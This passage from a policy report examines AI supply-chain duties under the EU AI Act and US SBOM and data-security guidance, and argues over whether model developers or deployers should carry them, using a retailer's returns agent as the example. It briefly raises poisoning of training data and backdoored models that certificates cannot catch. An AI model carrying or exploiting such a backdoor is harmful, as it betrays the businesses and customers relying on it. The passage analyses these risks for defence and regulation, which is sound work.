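| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates as for its provider |

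Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

For general-purpose models, Article 53 addresses some gaps in the retailer's record. The developer must tell companies that build on its model what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it curated the data. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the retailer can expect a description rather than a list of documents. If the retailer rents a finished agent, the developer must give this information to the chat vendor instead. Developers of open models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary of training content.

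Tuning rarely makes a retailer responsible for the whole model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on a few thousand traces uses a tiny fraction of that.

Article 15, the Act's main rule on poisoning, requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of tools, services and components about the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act would therefore not require a project like LiteLLM to sign such an agreement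 for its open-source library, even with a company whose high-risk system depends on it.

High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not handling ordinary returns. The retailer would have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, but Article 15 would not require it to protect the returns agent against poisoning. The same model and packages would come under stricter rules in a hiring tool, although an attacker could compromise both products in the same way.

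### American guidance

The American guidance is voluntary and is meant for all kinds of organisations. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with agencies from several other countries, sets a baseline for software records. It replaces a list from 2021 and also applies to AI software and cloud services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). Under the guidance, organisations that buy or operate software should request these records, so our retailer would be expected to ask its chat vendor for them. AI systems may need additional fields, according to Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The G7 document supplies some, including the model's lineage, a hash of its files and the flow of data to outside services.

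In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from three allied countries advise companies to track where data comes from, verify it with hashes and signatures, and consider asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromises. Such a certificate has limited value because it covers only known compromises. A seller could honestly sign one for a model with a backdoor that nobody had found.

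The American documents cover methods in more detail, while the EU Act is more specific about who must achieve what. Neither creates much pressure in the case of the returns agent, because the retailer is free to ignore the American advice and the EU's binding rule on poisoning probably does not cover the agent.

### Who should carry the duties

One argument for placing duties on model developers is that only they can examine the pretraining data or repair the foundation model. Regulators could also cover much of the market by inspecting a handful of companies, because nearly all prominent agents outside China are built on three model families. A single repair by the developer would reach every customer. Without it, thousands of retailers would each have to discover the same fault and work around it in their prompts.

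Retailers also have little power to demand information through contracts. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. A small customer then gains little bargaining power by threatening to leave.

The case for placing duties on deployers is that they decide what the agent can do. A developer doesn't know that a retailer has connected its model to a database that strangers can write to, or that the agent can issue refunds without a limit. A perfect model would not have protected Drift's customers. If developers were liable for every use, they might forbid useful ones or raise prices for everyone.

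*AI Supply Chains* finds that tuning can undo a base model's fairness, though this makes the model do worse on other goals. Rules that apply only to the developer therefore can't guarantee how the finished product behaves. But a choice made upstream may leave a deployer unable to meet its own duties, so it would be unreasonable to hold the deployer alone responsible.

Many companies fit neither description. Drift's vendor stored the tokens, a data vendor sells the traces, and volunteers maintain some of the packages. A commercial vendor with access to hundreds of companies' records can reasonably bear strict security duties. A volunteer who gives code away can't take responsibility for everyone who installs it, so the companies that profit from using the code should check it or pay someone to do so.

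A duty can aim to stop a harm, correct it, compensate for it or prevent it, a distinction drawn by Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues. If a retailer's AI returns agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer can stop the harm by letting the customer appeal to a person, correct it by paying the refund, and compensate the customer for the delay. Preventing the next error may require a change to the model, which only its developer can make.

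This favours making the retailer answerable to the customer in every case, with a right to recover the cost from a supplier whose component failed. The retailer, rather than the customer, would have to find out which of a dozen companies caused the error. It could prove its claim only if it and its suppliers had recorded which model, data and software were in use that day.
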